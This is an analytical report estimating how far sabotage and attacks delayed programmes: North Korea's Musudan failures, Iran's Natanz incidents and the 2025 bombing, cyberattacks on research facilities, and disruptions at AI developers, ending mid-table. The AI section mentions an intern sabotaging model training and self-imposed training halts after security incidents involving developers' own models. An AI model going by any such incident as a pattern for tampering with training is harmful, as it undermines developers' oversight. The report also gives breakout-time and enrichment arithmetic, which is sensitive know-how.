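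Faulty parts are the hardest cause of failure to distinguish from sabotage. Elleman thinks North Korea acquired its R-27 technology in the 1990s, so any original engines were old by 2016. North Korea also bought small components abroad through intermediaries. But the *Times* reported that President Bush's administration had tried to slip defective parts into North Korea's supply chain. A bad valve could therefore be a manufacturer's mistake or American sabotage, and that sabotage need not have involved a cyberattack.

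### How many failures to expect

These causes could have operated together or affected different launches, and outsiders did not have the wreckage. They had to ask how many failures to expect without an attack, as analysts did with ordinary centrifuge breakage at Natanz. If each launch independently fails with probability q, the chance of at least seven failures in eight is

P = 8q⁷(1 − q) + q⁸

The first term is the chance of exactly seven failures, where the one success could be any of the eight launches, and the second is the chance of eight failures. The table's last column gives the equivalent result if the October missiles were not Musudans.

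| Normal failure rate | Where one might get it | Chance of at least 7 failures in 8 | Chance of at least 5 failures in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Top of the Star-Advertiser range | Less than 1 in a million | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 29% | Soviet tests of the R-27 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | Half of early tests fail | 4% | 11% |
| 60% | First ten tests of Russia's Bulava | 11% | 23% |
| 70% | First ten tests of the Soviet R-39 | 26% | 42% |
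| 90% | First ten Redstones, by Lewis's count | 81% | 89% |

Whether the Musudan's record looks suspicious depends on the failure rate considered normal. The Star-Advertiser article cites unnamed experts who put the rate for developmental flights at 5 to 10%. At that rate, chance could not plausibly explain the Musudan's failures. But that figure may include many later flights, made after engineers had corrected the worst faults, whereas all the Musudan launches were early ones.

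Other programmes' first flights went much worse. Schilling's account of the Atlas, America's first ICBM, implies five failures in seven flights. *R-39 flight test program* (2009) counts three successes in the first ten tests of the R-39, a Soviet submarine missile, and four in ten for the later Bulava. Lewis says nine of the first ten American Redstones failed, though he gives no source. North Korea's own long-range rocket programme had four failures before its first success, according to RSIS (2016), a school of international studies in Singapore.

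Schilling and Lewis chose their examples to show that new rockets often fail, which probably makes the normal failure rate look too high. The R-27 is a fairer comparison because the Musudan shares its basic design. The Federation of American Scientists records 12 successes in 17 launches from a ground platform in 1966 and 1967, a failure rate of 29%. But an experienced Soviet bureau built the R-27 and had already carried out 12 preliminary tests of the launch system. North Korea was modifying someone else's design with much less experience, so its normal failure rate was probably well above 29%.

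Elleman and Werk warned in a May 2016 article that fewer than half of North Korea's Musudans might reach their targets if it deployed them without flight tests. Most of the failures came later, so hindsight had little influence on this estimate. A normal failure rate of 50 to 70% therefore seems reasonable. The record would be unusual at the low end of that range and unremarkable at the high end.

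The probability that the United States did not sabotage the missiles also depends on how likely the record would be with sabotage, so the 4% and 26% are not enough to estimate it. If sabotage raised the failure rate to 90%, the chance of exactly seven failures in eight would be 38%, compared with 20% at a normal rate of 70% and 3% at a normal rate of 50%. The record would therefore be about twice as likely with sabotage as without it if the normal rate were 70%, and 12 times as likely if it were 50%. Someone who initially thought sabotage as likely as not should then put its probability at about 66% or 92%, respectively. Both figures would be lower if sabotage had a weaker effect.

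The calculation also assumes that launch failures are independent of one another, which is doubtful when hurried engineers launch the same faulty design again. If nobody knows how good the design is, and every failure rate from zero to 100% is equally likely, the average rate is still 50%, but every number of failures in eight launches, from zero to eight, is also equally likely. Seven or eight failures would then occur 22% of the time (two in nine) instead of 4%. A repeated design fault can therefore produce a long run of failures that looks like sabotage.

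### Whether the failures delayed the ICBM

Even if sabotage caused every Musudan failure, it need not have delayed an ICBM by several years. If the delay is measured to the first ICBM flight, on 4 July 2017, it cannot be longer than the time between the start of the attacks and that date. Obama gave his order in early 2014, so the limit is about three and a half years. Even a two-year delay would mean that, without sabotage, North Korea would have been ready to fly an ICBM in July 2015, nine months before it first launched a Musudan.

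The maximum delay from the Musudan's flight failures is shorter, because they began on 15 April 2016, less than 15 months before the ICBM flew. A longer delay would have to come from earlier damage, perhaps in ground testing. Schilling notes that North Korea showed a mock-up of the KN-08 ICBM in 2012 but had no successful ground test until 2016. He says the effects of a cyberattack could look like that, but he does not claim that one took place. A stricter milestone, such as a warhead proven to survive re-entry into the atmosphere, would allow for a longer delay because North Korea had not reached it by July 2017.

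The advocates made their claim four months before the ICBM flight, so the delay they claimed was the difference between two forecasts. In early 2011 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, said North Korea was within five years of being able to fire a long-range missile. Six years later, an official told the *Times* that estimates suggested North Korea could not strike the continental United States until 2020 or perhaps 2022. Subtracting Gates's date from the later ones gives an apparent delay of four to six years. The first ICBM flight came about a year and a half after Gates's date and about two and a half years before 2020. As with Iran, changes in forecasts are weak evidence of sabotage, especially since intelligence officials later admitted that they had underestimated North Korea's access to foreign expertise and Kim Jong Un's determination.

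The Musudan's failures at first affected the ICBM programme because both missiles used the same engine. 38 North's *North Korea's Large Rocket Engine Test* (2016) describes a ground test that April of a pair of joined R-27 engines, apparently for an ICBM. In September North Korea tested a different large engine, which Elleman thinks later powered the Hwasong-12 and Hwasong-14. The Diplomat's *The Hwasong-15* (2017) suggests that the Hwasong-15, the largest ICBM, used either the engine tested in September or a version of the one in the Hwasong-12 and Hwasong-14. Once the new engine worked, further Musudan failures no longer delayed the ICBM programme.

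Elleman suggests that the Musudan's failures prompted North Korea to look for this engine, which he believes came from Russia or Ukraine. The September test came only five months after the first failed launch, and he thinks the engine also needed a new or modified pump. North Korea could have bought the engines that quickly, but his estimate that they arrived within the previous two years also allows for a purchase before the Musudan's first flight. Other specialists believe North Korea developed the engine itself from foreign designs, according to CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* (2017), and NTI's *North Korea's Hwasong-12 Missile* also treats it as a North Korean design. In that case, the work almost certainly began before the 2016 launches, which would fit the *Times* account of an apparently parallel programme.

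The Musudan's failures are more likely to have hastened its end than to have started work on its replacement. If they led Kim to move engineers and money to the better engine sooner, they may have brought forward the first ICBM flight, in July 2017. If he had planned the change anyway, they may have made no difference to the date. A delay is plausible only if the Musudan's engine could have powered an ICBM before then, and in early 2016 North Korea had not flown even the Musudan, a simpler missile.

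## Explosion, blackout and bombing: estimates for Iran since 2020

Outsiders could not examine the wreckage of North Korea's missiles, but for three later attacks on Iran they had satellite images and, until June 2025, some inspections. An explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, a power failure hit the enrichment plant there in April 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. We include the bombing, although it was not a cyberattack, because several agencies estimated its effect within weeks and we can compare their assumptions about the same damage.

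### The assembly hall, July 2020

Iran began building the hall in 2012 to assemble advanced centrifuges, newer models that each do several times the enrichment work of an IR-1. It kept the hall closed after the 2015 nuclear agreement, which restricted such machines, and opened it in 2018 after President Trump left the agreement. *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) lists early theories about the blast, including a foreign cyberattack, a dissident group's bomb and a burst gas pipeline. An unnamed Middle Eastern official told American newspapers that Israel had planted a bomb, according to *Bad News* (The National Interest, 2020).

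Iranian officials estimated that the explosion had delayed production of advanced centrifuges by several months. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported the officials as saying that the whole nuclear programme had lost months, which is a much larger claim. Outside experts estimated delays of one or two years. The two-year figure, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Iran Suffer Nuclear Setback*, was for bringing thousands of advanced centrifuges into operation. The ISIS figure of at least a year was the time Iran would need to replace the building.

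ISIS also noted that the original hall took from 2012 to 2016 to finish and expected a replacement to take nearly as long, according to Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported*. The original construction time is a weak guide, because for part of that period Iran was negotiating limits on the machines the hall was built for and had little reason to hurry.

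| Milestone | Estimate in 2020 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement hall | At least a year, perhaps nearly four | Still not operating in November 2025 |
| First advanced cascade at the main plant | None published | Enriching in November 2020 |
| Thousands of advanced centrifuges running | Delay of up to two years | About 9,200 running in May 2025 |

Replacing the building has taken longer than anyone predicted. That autumn, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly Plant* explained that Iran had decided to put the new hall inside a mountain near Natanz, and that the hall would need clean rooms and equipment that Iran could only smuggle in. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, found the mountain complex still unfinished more than five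 years after the explosion.

*Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) records that Iran announced in July 2020 that it would move advanced centrifuges from its pilot plant to the main plant, and that the first cascade of 174 was enriching uranium there by November. Losing the assembly hall could not delay these centrifuges because they had already been built. Iran also set up an interim assembly centre instead of waiting for a replacement hall. By May 2025 it had about 9,200 advanced centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow, not counting the pilot plant.

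Whether Iran would have had 9,200 centrifuges sooner without the explosion depends on how many the old assembly hall would have produced. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the hall could assemble several thousand a year. At 3,000 a year from July 2020, Iran would have had 9,200 by about August 2023, 21 months before the count in May 2025. At 2,000 a year, it would have had them only three months before the count. A delay of nearly two years is therefore credible only if the hall would have been busy from the start, and the institute's *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility* reports that Iran's spokesman denied it was operating at all. Iran may also have built 9,200 centrifuges well before all of them were running, which would make the delay shorter.

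A missed target is also imperfect evidence of how long an attack delayed a programme. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, report significant delays in Iran's plans, including its goal of deploying 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021. Iran's parliament wrote that goal into law in December 2020, five months after the hall was destroyed. The shortfall therefore shows that the goal was too ambitious for a damaged industry, but not what an undamaged one would have achieved. In June 2021 a drone also struck the factory at Karaj that made centrifuge components, and by January 2022 Iran had moved that work to Isfahan. Outsiders cannot divide the delay between the two attacks, especially as Iran stopped giving the IAEA its centrifuge production records in February 2021.

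### The blackout, April 2021

On 11 April 2021, five days after Iran and the United States had begun indirect talks on restoring the nuclear agreement, the centrifuges at Natanz lost power. Israeli media at first attributed the failure to a cyberattack. A timeline from the United States Institute of Peace cites a *New York Times* report that an explosion hit the power supply and that the damage could take up to nine months to repair fully. Alireza Zakani, the head of the Iranian parliament's research centre, claimed that someone had hidden 300 pounds of explosives in equipment Iran had sent abroad for repair, and that the blast had destroyed "thousands of centrifuges". Iran blamed Israel, and the White House denied any American involvement.

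The early nine-month figure is an estimate of the interruption and Zakani's is a count of the damage he claimed, so neither measures the delay to the programme. Zakani's number is at least possible, since the agreement had allowed the plant 5,060 IR-1s, but it came from a politician rather than the people who ran the plant.

Converting damage into delay requires the breakout time, which is how long a country would take to enrich enough uranium for one bomb once it decided to. In early 2021 the usual estimate for Iran was two or three months. If the blackout had halved Iran's enrichment capacity and nothing else had changed, the breakout time would have doubled to four to six months, then shrunk as Iran made repairs.

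But Iran, which had been enriching uranium to 20% since January, began enriching to 60% within days of the blackout.

### How to count the move to 60%

Breakout time is roughly W / c, where W is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb and c is the rate at which the plant can do it. With 0 and 1 again marking the course without and with the attack, the change is

ΔB = W₁/c₁ − W₀/c₀

Sabotage lowers c, which makes ΔB larger. A more highly enriched stockpile lowers W, which makes ΔB smaller. If the victim's response cuts W by a larger proportion than the sabotage cuts c, the victim ends up closer to a bomb than it would have been without the attack.

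The reductions in W are large. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that a plant of 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could do about 12,000 SWU a year. The table below uses their figures for natural uranium and the 60% material, and the figures for 20% material come from the standard enrichment formula.

| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Time at full capacity | Time at half capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
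| Natural uranium | About 4,000 SWU | 4 months | 8 months |
| 20% | About 300 SWU | 9 days | 18 days |
| 60% | 96 SWU | 3 days | 6 days |

With enough uranium enriched to 60%, the plant could produce weapons-grade uranium faster at half capacity than it had at full capacity with 20% material. It would have to lose about two thirds of its centrifuges before the damage cancelled the benefit of starting with the more enriched stock.

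This advantage takes time to build up. Enriching to 60% leaves the total work for a bomb unchanged but does most of it before anyone decides to build one, and in 2021 Iran had to do that work with a damaged plant. The sabotage would have had nearly its full effect on a dash that began the day after the blackout, because Iran had no 60% uranium yet. By May 2025 a dash would have started from about 409 kg of 60% uranium, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran might enrich enough for five weapons in about a week.

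The blackout explains only part of that improvement. Advanced centrifuges had multiplied Iran's capacity in the meantime, and Iran had already raised its enrichment level in 2019 and again in January 2021, so it might have gone to 60% later anyway. The attack contributed only to the extent that it made Iran take that step sooner. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the decision, but going to 60% also gave Iran leverage in the talks, and outsiders do not know what Iran would have done without the blackout.

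Other responses do not change W or c but make the programme harder to monitor or attack. Rouhi predicted in July 2020 that sabotage would strengthen the hardliners who wanted to restrict inspections, and that Iran would move sensitive work underground. Iran announced the mountain site that September and stopped applying extra inspection measures in February 2021. These events matched the prediction, but it is hard to know how much the explosion contributed, because the killing of nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 and American sanctions also encouraged this kind of response.

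### The bombing of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in by striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded from IAEA reports that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The attacks also wrecked the plant that made uranium hexafluoride and most of the workshops that made centrifuges, and Israel killed about a dozen leading scientists.

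| Who | Figure | Kind of figure | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), leaked | Months | Delay | The programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | Time still needed | A few cascades enriching again |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis | A year | Time still needed | One weapon |
| US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Time still needed | One weapon |
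| CSIS | 1 to 3 months, or at least 6 to 12 | Time still needed | Enriched uranium for one weapon |
| Israeli military sources | At least a couple of years | Delay | All the activities a weapon requires |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Delay | Ability to develop nuclear weapons |

Most of these estimates come from two CSIS publications, *Disruption or Dismantlement* and *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Israeli military's figure is from The Jerusalem Post, and the US intelligence range is from a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

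Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates give the delay and others give the time Iran still needed. The American agencies thought Iran was three to six months from a weapon before the bombing and nine to 12 months afterwards, so the delay was three to nine months. The DIA's leaked assessment of a setback of months caused a political row, but it is close to what the wider intelligence community apparently believed. Acton and Lewis's estimate of a year is also consistent with the agencies' figures, because it is the time Iran still needed after the bombing.

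The longer estimates mostly concern rebuilding Iran's enrichment industry rather than making one bomb. CSIS assumes that Iran can make only 75 to 100 centrifuges a month after the bombing. At that rate, replacing 22,000 would take 18 to 24 years. Iran would presumably rebuild its workshops and speed up, but "many years" is clearly a reasonable estimate for restoring the industry. For one bomb, Iran would need 96 SWU if it could still reach its 60% uranium. By Lincy and Milhollin's figures, a single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, less than 1% of the machines Iran lost, could supply that in about a month.

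### Surviving uranium and surviving centrifuges

Even estimates of how long Iran would need to make one bomb varied, because nobody outside Iran knew how much uranium and how many centrifuges had survived. In the first of two cases CSIS considered, Iran keeps its stockpile and has thousands of centrifuges hidden elsewhere. It needs about six weeks to install nine cascades and another five to ten days to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, which gives a breakout time of one to three months.

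In the second case, Iran has lost its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% and starts again from material enriched to between 2% and 5%. Restoring enough manufacturing takes six months to a year, installing 15 to 20 cascades takes ten to 12 weeks, and enrichment takes one or two months. CSIS put the total at six to 12 months or more. Done in sequence, these steps would take nine to 17 months, so CSIS's six-month figure requires some of them to overlap.

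This second case still assumes that Iran has thousands of centrifuges in storage. Fifteen to 20 cascades contain roughly 2,400 to 3,600 machines, and building them all at 75 to 100 a month would alone take two to four years. Estimates can therefore range, without exaggeration, from a few weeks if the uranium and the stored centrifuges both survived to the Israeli military's figure if both are gone.

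However, enrichment may not have been on the critical path. Before the bombing, American analysts thought Iran needed one or two weeks to enrich enough uranium for a bomb and at least three months to build a weapon it could deliver. If Iran did most of the other work in parallel, enrichment could finish perhaps two months late without delaying the weapon, allowing some time to turn the gas into metal and machine it. Lengthening the breakout time from two weeks to two months would then hardly delay the bomb.

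The damage to weapons work therefore matters more than the number of centrifuges. The Israeli military sources argued that they had bombed nearly all of this work, including the production of uranium metal, and that Iran would need a couple of years to redo it. They focused on the right bottleneck, but they were judging their own operation. They also described Iran's position before the war, a few months from several usable weapons, as a worst case, whereas their estimate for afterwards allows for the practical difficulties of digging out equipment and finding new buildings. Comparing the two makes the setback look longer than it would if both estimates used the same assumptions.

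The estimates also used different definitions of a weapon. Before the war, Mossad thought Iran could make a crude device in 15 days, while American estimates were for a weapon that Iran could deliver. Intelligence services also made different assumptions about what Iran would do after the bombing. According to CSIS, Mossad reportedly expected Iran to abandon the bombed sites, while American officials seemed to expect Iran to repair them.

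Albright and colleagues checked the sites by satellite five months later and found that Iran had made minimal progress in rebuilding. It did not appear able to enrich uranium or make centrifuges in any significant quantity. They saw no sign of the few cascades that Grossi had said Iran could have running again, though he had not predicted that it would. They saw more activity at sites connected with weapons work. Iran had cleaned up at least three of these, perhaps to salvage equipment or remove evidence, and had nearly finished a new building at a fourth site, which Israel had destroyed in 2024.

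### The stockpile and the attacks of 2026

The disagreement about the 60% uranium has lasted because inspectors have not seen it since the bombing. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister told Grossi that Iran had taken special measures to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean Iran had moved it. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September but declared the agreement void in November, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report.

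Bombing may not be able to rule out the quick route either. The United States hit the Isfahan tunnels with cruise missiles because it expected even its largest bunker-busting bomb to fail at that depth. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports ISIS estimates that Isfahan holds 265 to 287 kg of the roughly 440 kg stock and that Fordow may hold up to 80 kg, with the rest at Natanz. On those figures, at least 70 kg would be at Natanz. The IAEA reckons that the whole stock would be enough for ten bombs, or about 44 kg each, so each of the three stores could supply at least one bomb. To rule out the quick route, an attacker would have to deny Iran all three.

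A new war began on 28 February 2026, and American strikes were under way again in July after an April truce. As of May, however, US intelligence had not changed its estimate of nine to 12 months. Reuters' sources explained that the Americans had concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel hit some nuclear ones, including a uranium-processing plant. Eric Brewer, who once led US assessments of Iran's programme, said Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that ISIS, however, found that month that the strikes had caused a major setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons. Albright told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. An estimate based mainly on the surviving uranium could stay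 the same even as that damage grew.

The agencies' estimate of nine to 12 months counts from whenever Iran decides to build a weapon, so it did not fall between June 2025 and May 2026. If the count had started in June 2025, the time remaining should have fallen to two months or less by May 2026. The absence of an Iranian bomb by November 2026 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 did not narrow the range. Inspectors still could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all of it in peaceful use. It also did not know the location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit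 the plant the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. If the plant survived with working centrifuges, the first of the CSIS cases would be close to the truth. If Iran had never equipped it, or the missiles destroyed it, Iran would need centrifuges hidden elsewhere to build a bomb quickly.

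JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it. The loss of inspections offsets the damage from the bombing in a way that breakout time does not measure. Other governments need warning, which is the breakout time minus the time they take to notice that a dash for a bomb has begun. Before the bombing, the breakout time was a week or two, but inspectors were often on site. If it is now two months and nobody notices for three, the bombing has lengthened Iran's route to a bomb but left other governments with no warning. Satellites reduce that risk only partly. In late November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reported that ISIS had found a fortified tunnel site between Isfahan and Natanz, which Iran had started in December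 2025 and was building unusually fast. ISIS thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

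## Interruptions at research institutes and AI developers

Inspectors cannot see Iran's damaged sites, but several research institutes hit by cyberattacks have published when their services stopped and when they came back. The cases here are a telescope in Chile, an X-ray source in Berlin and three British supercomputers. None of the intruders is known to have wanted to delay research, so the cases are weak evidence of what a determined saboteur could do.

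| Facility | Stopped | What kept running | First partial service | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA telescope, Chile | 29 October 2022 | No observing | Email by 18 November; observing after 48 days | Website and test systems still missing in late December |
| BESSY II X-ray source, Berlin | 15 June 2023 | A separate light source on the institute's books | X-rays after 18 days; general users after four and a half months | All instruments reconnected after about 13 months; user service still incomplete |
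| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May 2020 | Jobs already queued, at least at first | None recorded before the restart | 21 May 2020 |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May 2020 | Nothing recorded | None recorded before the restart | 22 May 2020 |
| Isambard, south-west England | May 2020 | Queued jobs, for a time | One part by 26 May | Another part still offline on 26 May |

### A telescope and an X-ray source

ALMA is an array of radio antennas in the Chilean Andes. When it was hit by a cyberattack in 2022, staff quickly isolated the antennas, the scientific data archive and the correlator, which combines the antennas' signals. But the attack had reached communication and other operational systems, which forced the observatory to stop all observations, according to ESO's *ALMA Update on the Recovery from Cyberattack* (2022). By 18 November the staff had email again and were aiming to resume observations before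 the end of the year.

They met that target. ALMA (2022) announced on 19 December that the telescope had resumed observing 48 days after the suspension, and that the website and the test systems would follow in the coming weeks. *Chile's ALMA observatory resumes work after cyberattack* (2022) mentions that the observatory was still publishing on a provisional website two days later. The forecast of 18 November was accurate, probably because the people who made it knew what they had lost and were in charge of the repairs, advantages that outsiders estimating a rival's recovery don't have.

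The interruption in Berlin lasted much longer. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin runs BESSY II, an X-ray source that supplies many experimental stations, called beamlines, which visiting scientists apply to use. After the attack, the institute shut down all its computer systems and, as a precaution, stopped BESSY II. Helmholtz (2023) reported that the X-rays were back on 3 July. Germany's national metrology institute could use them at once because its stations there had their own network. A separate light source that Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin operates for metrology had never stopped.

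Most other scientists had to wait. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin's *timeline since the cyber attack on 15 June 2023* says user operation restarted in the week of 30 October, with 20% of the beamlines running. Adlershof's *All BESSY II instruments reconnected to the network* reports that every station could record data again about thirteen months after the attack, though full user service had not yet been restored. The interruption therefore lasted 18 days if measured to the return of the X-rays, four and a half months if measured to the restart of user operation, and about thirteen months if measured to the return of data recording at every station. An outsider relying on a press release about the X-rays would have estimated 18 days.

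The timeline is detailed enough to estimate lost output in weeks of full operation. The last row assumes the share stayed at 60% until all the instruments were back in operation.

| Period | Length in weeks | Beamlines running | Loss (weeks of full operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to end of October 2023 | 20 | Counted as none | 20 |
| To early January 2024 | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| To mid-February 2024 | 6 | 33% | 4 |
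| To mid-April 2024 | 8 | 45% | 4.4 |
| To mid-July 2024 | 13 | 60% | 5.2 |

The total is about 42 weeks if the beamlines came back all at once on each date, or about 37 if they came back steadily between the dates. Both figures are probably too high because they count the metrology stations as idle during the first period and don't subtract the maintenance breaks that BESSY II would have had anyway. Even so, the institute lost most of a year's user experiments, although the attack stopped the X-rays for less than three weeks.

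The institute spent much of that time moving its beamlines one after another to a redesigned network, instead of restoring the old one, and replacing its email system. Staff got their accounts back only after six months, according to HIFIS (2024), a computing service shared by the Helmholtz research centres. Less cautious managers could perhaps have reconnected the old network sooner and accepted the risk of a second attack.

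### The supercomputers of May 2020

That month an intrusion spread through academic computing centres in several European countries. Researchers often hold accounts on more than one machine, so a break-in at one centre gave the others reason to stop operating. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a day-by-day account from Bath, where Davenport led the response. The press reported that the attackers were stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but he and others suspected that this was a cover.

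Bath's machine, Balena, was offline for nine days, and much of the work done in that time was abandoned. A system administrator tried to rebuild it on a newer version of its operating system but ran into technical problems. On 20 May the team gave up on the newer version and chose an updated copy of the old one, and users regained access two days later. The team still didn't know how the intruders had gained control, so it could not be sure that it had fixed the vulnerability. Davenport writes that six years later the method is still unknown outside classified circles.

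The length of this interruption therefore depended partly on how much risk Davenport was willing to accept. He also limited how many people the response affected. Usual practice would have been to reset the passwords of all 25,000 people at the university, days before its first online examinations, but he reset only those of recent users of Balena, which had about 400 users in all. If someone else had been in charge, the same intrusion and damage could have led to disruption across the whole university.

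ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, stopped from 11 to 21 May. SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020) quotes its operators as saying that running and queued jobs would continue while users were locked out. Isambard, a regional machine, also kept running jobs for a while with its users locked out. Its administrators then purged the remaining jobs and began patching, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

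Estimates of how much computing ARCHER lost depend on the statistic used. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) gives utilisation, the share of the machine in use, as 83% in April, 80% in May and 82% in June. These figures suggest the attack had little effect on use, but if the machine had been idle for ten of May's 31 days, utilisation over the whole month could have been at most 68%. Either queued jobs kept the machine busy for most of the outage, or the percentage excludes the hours when the service was down.

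A second statistic in the same report supports the latter explanation. The two research councils that share ARCHER used 76% of their total allocation that quarter, compared with 90% the quarter before, a fall of about 16%. Three power failures in June stopped the machine for another 3.6 days. Together with the ten days in May, that makes 13.6 of the quarter's 91 days, or 15%. The fall in use is close to the share of time lost, which suggests that the queued jobs saved little and that users did not make up the lost time by the end of June. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the pandemic was changing how people worked in those months. Blaming the whole fall on the intruders would overstate their effect by about a third, because the power failures also contributed.

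Users also did not all regain access at once after the restart, because each had to set a new password and upload a new login key. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May and were still at 1,633 in June.

### Lost and postponed work

These institutes cannot recover some of what they lost. ALMA can still observe a distant galaxy a year later, but not an outburst that brightened and faded in November 2022. A postponed experiment also takes time from another one unless the facility has spare hours, and the same applies to jobs on a supercomputer near full capacity. ARCHER's operators also reset its local file systems to their state before the intrusion, which would have removed anything added since.

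Stored results were less affected. ALMA's staff acted at once to protect the scientific data, and the observatory did not mention any loss in its announcements. At Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, staff could not access their old emails and contacts when the new email system started in July 2023, and the timeline does not show whether they ever recovered them.

The institutes give dates for services but not for rescheduling individual projects. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin had suspended all user experiments but still planned to hold its user meeting on 22 and 23 June 2023 (Adlershof, 2023). In January 2024 it opened a call for proposals for the second half of the year, and in February, eight months after the attack, outside scientists could again use the system for beamtime applications. Neither its timeline nor ALMA's announcements give the number of projects that lost their slot or later got another.

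Without that information, nobody can work out how long the interruptions delayed research. A chemist with other data to analyse may have lost no time during a three-month wait for X-rays, while a doctoral student with one experiment left may have lost all three months or found time at another X-ray source.

### The ByteDance intern

AI developers publish much less about their interruptions. The best-known case of sabotaged training came to light in October 2024 through rumours on Chinese social media. Posts claimed that an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had disrupted model training on more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

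ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training tasks of a research project. It called the rumoured figures seriously exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial projects or online services. In November the state-owned Legal Weekly reported that the company was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

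At an assumed price of $2 an hour per processor, 8,000 processors cost $384,000 a day. The sum claimed in court would pay for about three days of computing on all 8,000, and $10 million, the bottom of the rumoured range, would pay for 26 days.

The lawsuit gives some support to ByteDance's denial. The company had a motive to play down the damage in public, but a claimant in court usually asks for as much as it can justify, and ByteDance asked for about a tenth of the lowest rumoured loss. However, it may have seen no point in claiming tens of millions from a former intern, and may have left out losses it could not prove. The price of the computing also omits staff time, which could be the larger loss if researchers spent weeks looking for faults in their own code, as the engineers facing Fast16 may have done.

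None of these figures measures delay. ByteDance's statement implies that its commercial models did not depend on the affected project. If so, those models were not delayed, however many processors were involved. The project itself may have lost days or months, but the company has not published its schedule.

### Attacks on AI suppliers

The reported attacks of 2026 on companies that supply AI developers were mainly thefts. In the spring, hackers stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The same wave of attacks also gave hackers hidden access to developers' computers.

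Intruders breached Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, twice in October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that in the first breach they reached some customers' data sets and partly built models. The second breach went through an outside cloud provider. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* adds that Notion, a maker of note-taking software, cut its connection to Fireworks AI on 3 November and ended all use of it. This is the clearest stoppage in the reports on either supplier, and it was a customer's decision. Notion presumably had to find a replacement, but no figure exists for how long that took.

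The accounts of Mercor and Fireworks AI mention no halt in model training. The owner of a copied data set or model can still use it, so theft need not delay the victim, although it may help a competitor. If the owner fears that the intruders also altered something, it has to check, which can take time even if nothing was changed.

The lack of reported stoppages is weak evidence that there were none. A company usually has to tell customers if it loses their data, but it can keep quiet about losing a week of training. ByteDance confirmed its case only after rumours had spread, about two months after it dismissed the intern.

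### Halts that developers imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some work in summer 2026 after security incidents involving their own models, and both published dates for the halts that year. No hostile attacker was forcing them to stop, so the halts show how long a precautionary stop can last but not how long an attack would delay work.

Most of the halts involved reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks and the software around them form an RL environment. Pre-training is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.

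| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
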